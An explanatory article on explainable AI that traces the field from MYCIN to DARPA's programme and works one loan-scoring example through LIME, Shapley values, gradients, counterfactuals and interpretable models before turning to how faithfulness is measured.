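# Explainable AI as a Research Field: Explanation Methods, Who Judges Them, and Whether They Help Lay Users

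## What is explainable AI, and whom is it for?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that builds and studies ways of making AI systems' outputs understandable to people. It covers methods ranging from the short list of reasons a bank sends when it refuses credit to the tools AI companies use to look inside their own language models. Most accounts trace the name to a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, announced in 2016, but researchers were already building explanations into medical programs in the 1970s.

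The field's stock example is a bank that uses a model to score loan applications. An applicant who is turned down wants to know why, whether the bank has a fact wrong, and what would change the decision. The engineer who maintains the model worries that it has learned some quirk of the training data, such as a field that clerks left blank more often for people who later defaulted. The loan officer can overrule the score and must decide that day whether to do so for this applicant. The regulator is concerned less with one refusal than with all of them together, and wants to know whether the bank understands the model it relies on and whether the model discriminates unlawfully.

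A single explanation is unlikely to satisfy all four. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, relays guidance from international insurance supervisors that firms should fit the depth of an explanation to its reader, with more technical detail for auditors and supervisors than for policyholders.

### The basic terms

A *black-box model* is one whose path from input to output a person can't follow, either because it is too complex, as in a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, or because its owner keeps it secret, as a lender might with a simple scorecard. An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow directly. For example, a lender might refuse anyone who has an unpaid debt or whose repayments would exceed a third of their income, and approve everyone else. An applicant who had those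 rules could work out the decision themselves.

Nobody can follow how a large neural network reaches its results, so researchers supply a *post hoc explanation*, an account produced after the fact for a model that wasn't designed for people to follow. A second algorithm usually produces this account. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) find some irony in adding another layer of complicated software to explain the first. Two forms of explanation are especially common. A *feature attribution*, the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP, gives each part of the input a number for its share in the result. A *counterfactual explanation* names a change to the input that would have changed the result, such as a higher income that would have got an applicant the loan.

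Explanations also differ in scope. A *local explanation* accounts for one output ("your short credit history counted most against you"), and a *global explanation* describes the model's behaviour as a whole ("across all applicants, credit history counts most"). The refused applicant needs a local explanation, while a global one is more useful to someone looking for bias across thousands of decisions. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou, 2020), a review of 64 papers, also describes these separate uses.

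Two further terms describe the quality of an explanation, and much of the field's trouble comes from confusing them. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, and *plausibility* is how right it seems to the reader. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender's refusal that cites "employment stability" although the model never used it. Many applicants would accept that reason, because lenders ought to care about steady work. If the model did use the age of the applicant's car, a letter giving that reason would be faithful, but most people would find it baffling.

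*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the US rule on credit refusals, requires a lender that refuses someone based on a scoring system to give only reasons that the system scored. The comment gives "age of automobile" as an example of a reason the lender must disclose even if the applicant cannot see its bearing on credit. Faithful explanations of the same refusal can still differ. To pick out the main reasons, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who barely passed or with the average among all applicants, and the two comparisons can produce different reasons.

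### What an explanation is for

An engineer wants an explanation to debug the model, a loan officer to support a decision, an applicant to contest one, and a bank to show a regulator that it complies. Winning trust underlies all of these purposes, and Gerlings and colleagues found it to be a major driver of the literature. Trust differs from the other purposes because pursuing it does not expose a false explanation. An engineer who debugs from an unfaithful explanation will sooner or later find that the repair did not work, but a bank that wants customers to trust its model succeeds as soon as they find the explanation plausible.

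An explanation that serves one purpose can also defeat another, even when everyone is honest about the model. Martens and colleagues describe a credit card company whose fraud detector flags suspicious payments and tells the customer why. The reason might be that the amount was round, such as exactly $500, or that a transfer in China came within ten hours of a purchase in an American shop. An honest cardholder can respond to that immediately, but a thief with a stolen card can use the same message to avoid detection next time by choosing an uneven amount and waiting a day. The more the explanation helps cardholders contest a block, the more it helps thieves evade the detector. A vaguer message would protect the detector but leave the cardholder with little to argue against. The case is invented, but it needs no unusual assumptions. A better explanation method would not remove the conflict,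 so somebody has to decide which purpose comes first.

### Two meanings of "why"

Why a model refused an applicant is a question about software, while why the applicant is a bad credit risk is a question about their life. A correct answer to the first can leave the second unanswered, because most models learn which things occur together in past data, not what causes them. Suppose owners of old cars have defaulted more often. The car's age may then be the true reason for the refusal, yet buying a newer car on credit would improve the applicant's score while making them more likely to default. The CFPB comment requires lenders to answer only the first question. A lender can give "length of residence" as the reason without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

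Specialists also confuse explaining a model with explaining the world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists misreadings from published applied papers, including the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". No standard attribution method supports that claim without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) treats assuming that what holds in the model also holds in the world as a separate error from mistaking correlation for causation. A researcher can correctly identify what causes what inside the model and still be wrong to expect the same causes outside it.

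*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) provides experimental evidence about *lay users*, people without AI training who use an AI system or live with its decisions. Tešić and Hahn asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary, and showed them nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a rented penthouse. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The last group also read a counterfactual for every factor, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

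Participants rated how strongly each factor is associated with a high salary, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom act on it. Hearing about the system and its prediction shifted the first rating, and the counterfactuals made no significant further difference. The prediction alone had no detectable effect on the second rating, but people who had read the counterfactuals were more willing to recommend that Tom act on the factors. The explanations therefore changed beliefs about what raises a salary, while beliefs about what predicts one stayed roughly the same. The groups were small, about thirty people each, and the AI system was fictional, though the effect seemed to hold across the factors. In a second experiment, which brought the total to 364 participants, a warning that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes weakened the effect.

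### From MYCIN to DARPA

The gap between the two questions is nearly as old as explanation research. MYCIN, an *expert system* built at Stanford in the 1970s, asked physicians about a patient with a bacterial infection and recommended antibiotics. Expert systems reason with if-then rules taken from human specialists. MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid for its programmers. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project, Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP to help him find bugs. The team then realised that the same rule in English would partly justify to a doctor why the program was asking a question. Years later, 200 physicians surveyed ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for such a system.

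*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the mature version of MYCIN's explanation system. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, to the facts it needed, and recorded every goal and rule it tried in a tree. When it asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The program then went one step up the tree and printed the rule: given the organism's known stain, shape and use of oxygen, an infection from outside the hospital would be strong evidence for a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY went up another step. HOW went down the tree, towards the evidence. When a doctor asked how MYCIN had established the result of a stain test, it replied, "You said so." These explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful because MYCIN displayed the rules it was actually running.

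MYCIN could explain its own behaviour by citing its rules, but it could not explain the medicine behind them. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under eight. As Clancey pointed out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the program had no record of the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey discovered how much this mattered when he built a teaching program, GUIDON, on top of MYCIN's rules and was surprised by how little the explanations could do for medical students. Students need to be told why a rule holds, which a practising doctor may already know.

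Fitting explanations to the reader is an old idea too. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe describe a prototype that let users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. When a user at level 3 asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, the program answered that the gland raises calcium in the blood and the calcium causes the stones. It left out the intermediate step, the breakdown of bone, until the user asked for more.

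Interest faded along with expert systems. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, dates the early burst of work to more than three decades before the revival he describes. By then, MYCIN's approach was unusable for deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data and produces no hand-written rules to translate into English. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, give this opacity as the reason for renewed research. They add that the old systems had also fallen short, because a summary of a program's inner workings often did not give users the understanding they needed.

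DARPA's programme is the best-known product of the revival. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) dates its conception to 2015 and its research to 2017–2021. Gunning presented the plan to prospective bidders in August 2016, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Eleven teams developed explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The explanations were meant for end users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up a system's recommendation. DARPA wanted these users to understand the system's reasons, its strengths and weaknesses, and how it would behave in future, and it required experiments on people to test whether they did. DARPA made this explicit commitment to users shortly before Miller and two colleagues, in 2017, accused XAI researchers of designing explanations for themselves.

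### "Explainable", "interpretable", "mechanistic"

DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" and "transparent" to signal its interest in how people understand explanations. Other writers distinguish the terms differently or not at all. Miller uses "interpretability" and "explainability" to mean the same thing, how well a person could understand a decision, and reserves "explanation" for the act of explaining a decision to someone. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for organising explanation methods, finds no consensus on the terms. Some authors hold that a transparent model explains its outputs by default, while others hold that a model can be interpretable and still yield no valid explanation. Many surveys and applied papers use the terms interchangeably.

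Official definitions vary just as much. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote US agencies that define explainability as how an AI approach "uses inputs to produce outputs". The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, asks for easy-to-understand information that shows the people affected how the system reached its result. A bank that documents its system in a technical file no customer could read might meet the US definition but not the OECD's.

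*Mechanistic interpretability*, the study of a neural network's internal computations, shares the aim of XAI in the broad sense but developed separately. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) traces much of its early research to blogs and forums such as LessWrong, and describes two communities that clashed before they began to borrow from each other. Their methods also differ. Feature attribution aims to identify which inputs mattered to an output, whereas mechanistic work aims to find what the network computes on the way, and tests its findings by changing the computation.

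Even so, some techniques belong to both categories. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read information, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the numbers inside a network. Probes are older than mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that an ordinary probe shows only that the information can be read from the network. It becomes a mechanistic tool when researchers use its results to alter the network's internal state and check whether the behaviour changes.

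## How do the main explanation methods work?

Suppose a lender's model gives every applicant a score and approves anyone who reaches 55. The applicant who wants an explanation has a low income and a high debt, and the lender has refused them. The model would give these scores to them and to three other people who are alike in everything else:

| Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
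| typical | typical | 70 | approve |
| low | typical | 60 | approve |
| typical | high | 50 | refuse |
| low | high | 30 | refuse |

A low income alone lowers the score by 10 points and a high debt alone lowers it by 20, but together they lower it by 40. The extra 10 points are an *interaction*, an effect that appears only when both conditions hold. The scores alone don't determine how to divide those points between income and debt, and explanation methods differ largely in how they handle them.

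The four scores in the table can be read directly, but a real model may have hundreds of inputs, far too many to tabulate. Many explanation methods still follow the same procedure as the table. They change part of the input, run the model again and record the result. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert and Lundberg, 2020) groups these methods together and distinguishes them by how they remove a feature, which output they explain, and how they summarize the results as one number per feature. A loan model can't run with the income field empty, so to remove income the analyst has to put another value there. The table uses the typical value.

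### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is "model-agnostic" because it works on any model the analyst can run, without access to its internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole but still behave simply near one input. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour near that input and presents the simple model as the explanation.

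The procedure first redescribes the input as a set of yes-or-no parts that a person would recognise, such as whether a word appears in an email or whether a patch of a photograph is visible or greyed out. It then switches parts off at random, often thousands of times, and runs the black-box model on each altered input. Each result gets a weight that shrinks with distance from the original. Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few of the parts. In symbols, it looks for

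$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here f is the black box, g is the simple model, z is an altered input and z′ is its yes-or-no description. Ω penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of words in the explanation. D is a distance, and σ, the *kernel width*, sets how quickly the weights fall with distance.

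For the refused applicant, there are only four inputs to try. Suppose a result's weight falls to a quarter for each feature that differs from theirs. The applicant's own case then has weight 1, the two cases with one change have weight 0.25, and the typical applicant has weight 0.0625. The best-fitting linear model starts at 76.4 and subtracts 18 for a low income and 28 for a high debt. Its score for the refused applicant is 30.4, close to the true 30. Its score for the typical applicant is 76.4 rather than 70, a larger error because that case's small weight gives it little influence on the fit.

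The LIME-style explanation is therefore −18 for income and −28 for debt. These add up to −46, more than the 40 points that separate the applicant from a typical one, because they are slopes of a fitted line, not shares of a total. The slopes also depend on how the neighbourhood is weighted. If all four cases count equally, they are −15 and −25. As the weights of the altered cases shrink towards zero, they approach −20 and −30. Debt counts for more under all these weightings, but the analyst can't determine from the loan model alone which pair to report.

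LIME assumes that the model is close to linear near the input and that the chosen parts of the input can account for the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the second assumption fails if a model classes photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tint, since no patch of the picture can explain that label. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the samples and showing the user the result. LIME's running time depends mostly on how long the black box takes to run. Explaining a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop with 5,000 samples, while explaining one from Google's Inception image network took about 10 minutes.

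Even a rough local fit can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it scored 94% on messages held back from training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group, so the classifier had learned a quirk of that collection that wouldn't help it classify messages from elsewhere.

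### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among the players. For a model, the features are the players and the score is the earnings. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

Two features allow two orders. Starting from the typical applicant's 70, a low income takes the score to 60 and a high debt then takes it to 30, so the changes are −10 and −30. In the other order, the debt takes the score to 50 and the income takes it to 30, a change of −20 each. The averages are −15 for income and −25 for debt. With M features, the general formula is

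$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

This rule is appealing because it follows from a few reasonable demands. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) lists four. The values must add up to the whole difference (here −40), two features that always contribute equally must get equal values, and a feature that never changes anything must get zero. If a game is a weighted sum of other games, its values must be the same weighted sum of theirs. Shapley proved that only his formula meets all four. In the loan example, the demands force an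 even split of the interaction's 10 points, so each feature gets 5. The even split is a convention about fairness between players, and nothing about lending or the applicant supports it over some other split.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the most widely used explanation method based on Shapley values. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all produce explanations of the same additive form. They argued that within this form only Shapley values satisfy three properties: the explanation matches the model's output for the given input, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) later proved a uniqueness theorem of this kind, with restricted versions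 of two of its conditions.

LIME usually breaks at least one of these properties because its designers chose the weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that would turn the same kind of regression into a Shapley calculation:

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where |z′| is the number of features that keep the applicant's values. For the loan, this gives infinite weight to the refused applicant and to the typical one, which forces the line through 30 and 70, and equal weight to the two cases in between. The fit then returns −15 and −25. This procedure, Kernel SHAP, lets an analyst estimate Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations.

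The uniqueness result holds only once the analyst has chosen what replaces the features outside S when computing v(S). Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the available choices give such different results that the uniqueness becomes meaningless. The loan calculation uses what they call Baseline Shapley, which takes the missing values from one reference case, here the typical applicant. If the lender instead compares the refused applicant with someone who only just passed, as the CFPB comment on credit refusals allows, the reference case in the table is the person with a low income and a typical debt, who scores 60. Both applicants then have the same income, so income gets 0 and debt gets −30.

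Another option, which Lundberg and Lee use to define SHAP, is to set v(S) to the average output among people who share the applicant's values for the features in S. Suppose half of the lender's past applicants had both a low income and a high debt, and the other half had neither. The average score is 50. Learning either fact lowers the expected score to 30, and then learning the other doesn't change it, so each feature gets −10, even though the model deducts twice as much for high debt alone as for low income alone. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses a similar pair of perfectly matched features to argue that this version can mislead. Sundararajan and Najmi show that it can even give a large value to a feature the model never uses, if that feature is correlated with one the model does use.

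There is still a case for the population version. Olsen and Christensen, who treat it as standard, point out that replacing features independently can break real dependencies in the data. An analyst might then run the model on a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history, where its output has little meaning. The choice seems to depend on the purpose. An analyst needs a reference case to check whether the model uses a forbidden feature, and needs the population to find out how much a fact about an applicant shifts the expected score.

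The choice of output also matters. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that a model's most important features can change depending on whether the analyst explains a probability, its log-odds or the final accept-or-reject decision. In the loan model, if approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, a low income never changes the decision, whichever feature is considered first, while a high debt always does. Income therefore gets 0, and debt gets −1, which accounts for the entire refusal.

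Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of features, or 2^M outputs for M features. That is 4 outputs for two features, 256 for eight and more than a million for twenty. Software therefore samples subsets or uses the structure of particular models. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. The population version also needs an estimate of the average output for each subset. Olsen and Christensen estimated these averages with TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables that can predict on a new table without retraining. TabPFN gave the most accurate Shapley values in most of their tests.

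Many SHAP implementations save time by assuming that features are independent. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods*, list this among SHAP's assumptions, although SHAP's definition does not require it. They also trained four models of similar accuracy to identify heart attack cases among 1,500 people and ranked the features of each with SHAP. Body mass index came third in one model and last in two others. A SHAP ranking therefore describes only one model, and if a lender replaces its model, the reasons for refusals are likely to change even if the accuracy does not.

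### Gradients and saliency maps

A small photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, far too many for an exact Shapley calculation. Neural networks allow a faster approach based on *gradients*, which measure how quickly an output changes as a number changes slightly. Developers already compute gradients to train these networks, and they can use the same method to compute the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel.

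Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to draw *saliency maps*, images that light up where the network is most sensitive. If S is the network's score for a class such as "dog" and I₀ is the photograph, then near I₀ the score is approximately linear:

$$S(I)\approx w^{T}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A pixel's brightness on the map is the size of its entry in w, or of the largest of its three entries if the photograph is in colour. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the bright areas matched the objects' locations by entering a 2013 contest for locating objects. Their system had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although its training data did not include the objects' locations.

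The loan score has a gradient only if it varies smoothly, so let i and d run from 0 (typical) to 1 (the applicant's value) for income and debt. The simplest formula that reproduces the table is 70 − 10i − 20d − 10id. At the refused applicant, where i and d both equal 1, the slopes are −20 for income and −30 for debt. LIME approached these same numbers as its neighbourhood shrank, because a gradient describes the smallest possible neighbourhood. A saliency map would drop the signs and show only 20 and 30.

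A feature's gradient can be zero even when that feature determined the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0. The problem is worse for the lender's final decision, which jumps at a score of 55 and is flat everywhere else, so almost every applicant's gradient would be zero.

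Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, starts from a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

From the typical applicant to the refused one, the slope for income changes steadily from −10 to −20 and the slope for debt from −20 to −30. The averages, −15 and −25, equal the Shapley values. The two methods don't always agree. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first input, while the Shapley calculation splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

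Gradient methods need access to the network's internals and a function smooth enough to have slopes, which rules out models built from decision trees. Integrated gradients take 20 to 300 gradient calculations for most networks. The analyst can check the arithmetic by adding up the values, which should equal the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. Choosing the baseline is harder. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image to represent the absence of any object, but they accept that random noise would also work. Because the formula multiplies by the difference from the baseline, a zebra's black stripes get no credit when the baseline is black.

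Such maps can help engineers find flaws in a network's design. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that screens molecules for potential drugs, several atoms in one molecule received identical values although they had different neighbours. This led them to discover that a design flaw kept the network from combining information about atoms with information about the bonds between them. Grad-CAM, another popular variant, computes gradients for a late layer of the network instead of for the pixels, and produces a coarser map that shows regions.

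### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations as something that a person could use without learning anything about the model's logic. Finding one is a search for the nearest input with the desired output:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

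Here x is the person's actual data, x′ is the altered version, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises outputs far from y′, and the second penalises large changes to x. The program finds the best x′ for some value of λ, then raises λ and repeats the search until the output is close enough to y′. It starts from several random points because the search can get stuck, and the different end points can serve as alternative explanations.

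For the refused applicant, lowering the debt to a typical level gives a score of 60 and approval. Raising the income to a typical level gives 50 and another refusal. Changing both gives 70, but the income change is unnecessary. If the only choices are the four cases in the table, the counterfactual explanation is that the lender would have approved the loan if the debt had been typical.

Everything depends on what "nearest" means. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race, and then looked for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. One above-average student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. Using the ordinary squared distance, the nearest average version of this student had a grade average of −1.6, an impossible value. Grades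 run over a much narrower range than exam scores, so the search treated a huge change in grades as a small step. The remedy was to divide each change by the feature's typical spread, the median absolute deviation (MAD), and add up the results:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The explanation then kept the student's grades the same and lowered the exam score to 32.4. For the two Black students in the table of results, the search also changed their race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that left race unchanged would not have shown that the predictions were independent of race, because each counterfactual describes only some of the things a decision depends on.

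Minimising the sum of absolute changes also tends to produce explanations that alter few features, which are easier to state. With the smooth version of the loan formula, minimising either the absolute or the squared changes brings the applicant to exactly 55. Minimising the sum of absolute changes leaves income unchanged and removes five-sixths of the excess debt, while minimising the sum of squared changes closes about a third of the income gap and two-thirds of the debt gap.

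Some changes are close by any measure and still impossible. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define *recourse* as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering things they can act on, and they add a set of permitted changes to the problem:

$$\min_{a\in A(x)}\ \mathrm{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=+1$$

where a is a change, A(x) contains the changes open to this person, and +1 means approval. The analyst can forbid any change to age, for example, or allow "has a PhD" to go from no to yes but not back. Ustun and colleagues deal only with linear models, and they restrict each feature to a grid of possible values so that a standard integer-programming solver can do the search. In their tests, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to return either the cheapest permitted change or a proof that there was none.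 The proof is valuable because an ordinary search that comes back empty may simply have missed something. If the refused applicant's debt is a student loan that they can't pay off early, income is the only thing left to change, and the best possible score is 50. No permitted change would get them the loan.

A single suggestion for reversing a decision may suit one person and be useless to another. In *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026) learn the distribution of people who received favourable decisions, shift it towards those who resemble the refused person, and draw samples from it, rather than searching for one nearest point. They discard any sample that the decision model would refuse or that breaks a constraint, then group the rest into clusters and suggest one from each, so the number of suggestions depends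 on how many distinct routes the person has. The samples tend to be realistic combinations of features because the distribution is learned from real favourable cases.

All of these searches treat a person's data as a list of numbers, and the simplest ones treat each number as independent of the others, although a higher income usually leads to higher savings. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) discusses the objection that a counterfactual describes a different situation without explaining how to reach it. One proposed alternative is to look for the smallest *intervention*, an action whose further effects a causal model calculates. The refused applicant who gets a better-paid job will at first score 50, but may use the money to pay off the debt and eventually score 70. An explanation that treats income as separate from debt would miss this route.

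Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out because accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. An important use of counterfactuals is also to help people find mistakes in their data, and if a clerk has typed the wrong debt, correcting it will not change the person's income. This reasoning suits someone contesting a past decision, but it is much less helpful to someone planning how to get a different decision next year.

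### One refusal, several explanations

All of the following describe the same model and the same applicant:

| Method | Low income | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| LIME-style fit, weight falls to 0.25 per change | −18 | −28 |
| Shapley values, compared with a typical applicant | −15 | −25 |
| Shapley values, compared with someone who just passed | 0 | −30 |
| Shapley values for the decision (approval = 1) | 0 | −1 |
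| Gradient at the applicant | −20 | −30 |
| Counterfactual, changing only this feature | 50, refuse | 60, approve |

All of these rows are correct, but they describe different things. The gradient gives the effect of a very small change, the Shapley values divide up a difference between two people, and the counterfactual gives a change that would be enough to change the decision. Reading one as though it were another leads to mistakes. An applicant who learns that income accounts for −15 might reasonably expect to gain 15 points from a better salary. They would gain 20, and the lender would still refuse them. Nobody in the loan example gains or loses exactly 15 points from income, because 15 is the average of a 10-point effect and a 20-point one. Ustun and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind give people no useful information about recourse.

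The counterfactual "You would have got the loan if your debt had been typical" doesn't mention income, which still lowers the score and would matter if the lender used the score to set an interest rate. The counterfactual also depends on the pass mark. If the lender raised the mark to 65, the applicant would need to change both income and debt, and if the lender lowered it to 50, changing either would be enough. The Shapley values for the score would stay at −15 and −25 whichever pass mark the lender used.

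For *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods. About 70% had used feature attribution, with 16 techniques among them, and about a quarter said unclear parameter choices were a difficulty.

### Concepts and sparse autoencoders

A heat map may show that a network relied on a patch of an animal's flank without showing whether the stripes, the colour or the outline mattered. *Concept-based methods* try to explain outputs in terms of concepts like these. In one common approach, the analyst collects images with and without stripes, runs them through the network, and trains a probe to tell the two groups apart from the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The probe defines a direction among those numbers that corresponds to "more stripes", and the analyst measures how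 the score for "zebra" changes along that direction. This takes little work beyond collecting the examples, but it works only if the concept corresponds to a direction, and the analyst can test only for concepts that somebody thought to collect examples of.

*Sparse autoencoders*, which Moshkovitz and colleagues class among the concept-based methods, need no list of concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the activations at one point in a larger one, usually a language model. In its basic form it works like this:

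$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1h+b_1),\qquad \hat h=W_2z+b_2,\qquad \min\ \|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|z_j|$$

The autoencoder turns the original activations, h, into a much longer list, z. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder then produces an approximate copy of the original, ĥ, from z. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalises large entries in z, so most entries are zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each remaining entry stands for something recognisable, such as a mention of a city or a line of computer code.

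Training does not name the entries, so researchers or another language model look at the texts that produce a high value for an entry and decide what they have in common. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder therefore assume that activations are sums of a few recurring ingredients and that people can identify those ingredients from examples. Training one takes many activations and a lot of computing power, especially for a big model. The analyst chooses where in the network to look, how long to make the list, and how heavily to penalise large entries. A heavier penalty gives a shorter description of each text but a worse copy of the activations.

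### Interpretable models

The alternative is to build a model that people can understand directly. Lundberg and Lee accept that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models wherever feasible.

The loan model could be one. Written out, it starts at 70 and subtracts 10 points for a low income, 20 for a high debt and another 10 for having both. A lender could simplify it further by dropping the last deduction, which would raise the refused applicant's score from 30 to 40 but leave all four decisions the same. LIME, Shapley values and gradients would then all give −10 for income and −20 for debt relative to a typical applicant, whatever the neighbourhood, because the model would no longer contain an interaction to divide between income and debt.

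An interpretable model needs no second algorithm to explain it, and its explanations always match it. The work goes into building the model instead, because someone has to choose the features and limit the number of rules. The model may also be less accurate. For example, if people with both a low income and a high debt default more often than the simplified scorecard's two separate deductions suggest, the scorecard rates them too highly, which could matter when the lender sets interest rates.

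A readable model can still leave some people with no way to get a loan. Ustun and colleagues point out that even a plain linear model can do this, for instance by relying on age, which applicants cannot change. The applicant can at least see this from the model's rules. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that large language models have no known interpretable design, and that post hoc methods are often the only tools available for them.

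## Do the methods describe the model correctly?

The loan model fits in a table of four rows, so anyone can check an explanation of it. If a method reported that debt had no effect on the score, the table would show the mistake. An explanation of a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers can't be checked this way. Nobody knows why the network gave its output, so people want an explanation but have no correct answer to compare it with. *XAI-Units* (2025) says that for feature attribution, the available measures in most cases give a rough idea of how one method compares with another, but not of how good any of them is.

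In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% of practitioners said that they compared explanations with expert knowledge. Such a comparison tests plausibility, not faithfulness. Nearly a quarter had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it.

### Measures that need no right answer

Researchers have devised measures of faithfulness that need only the model's outputs. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the output changes when the analyst removes the features the explanation ranks highest. *Sufficiency* is how much it changes when the analyst keeps only those features. *Infidelity* compares the output changes an attribution predicts with those that occur when the analyst alters the input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that these measures disagree.

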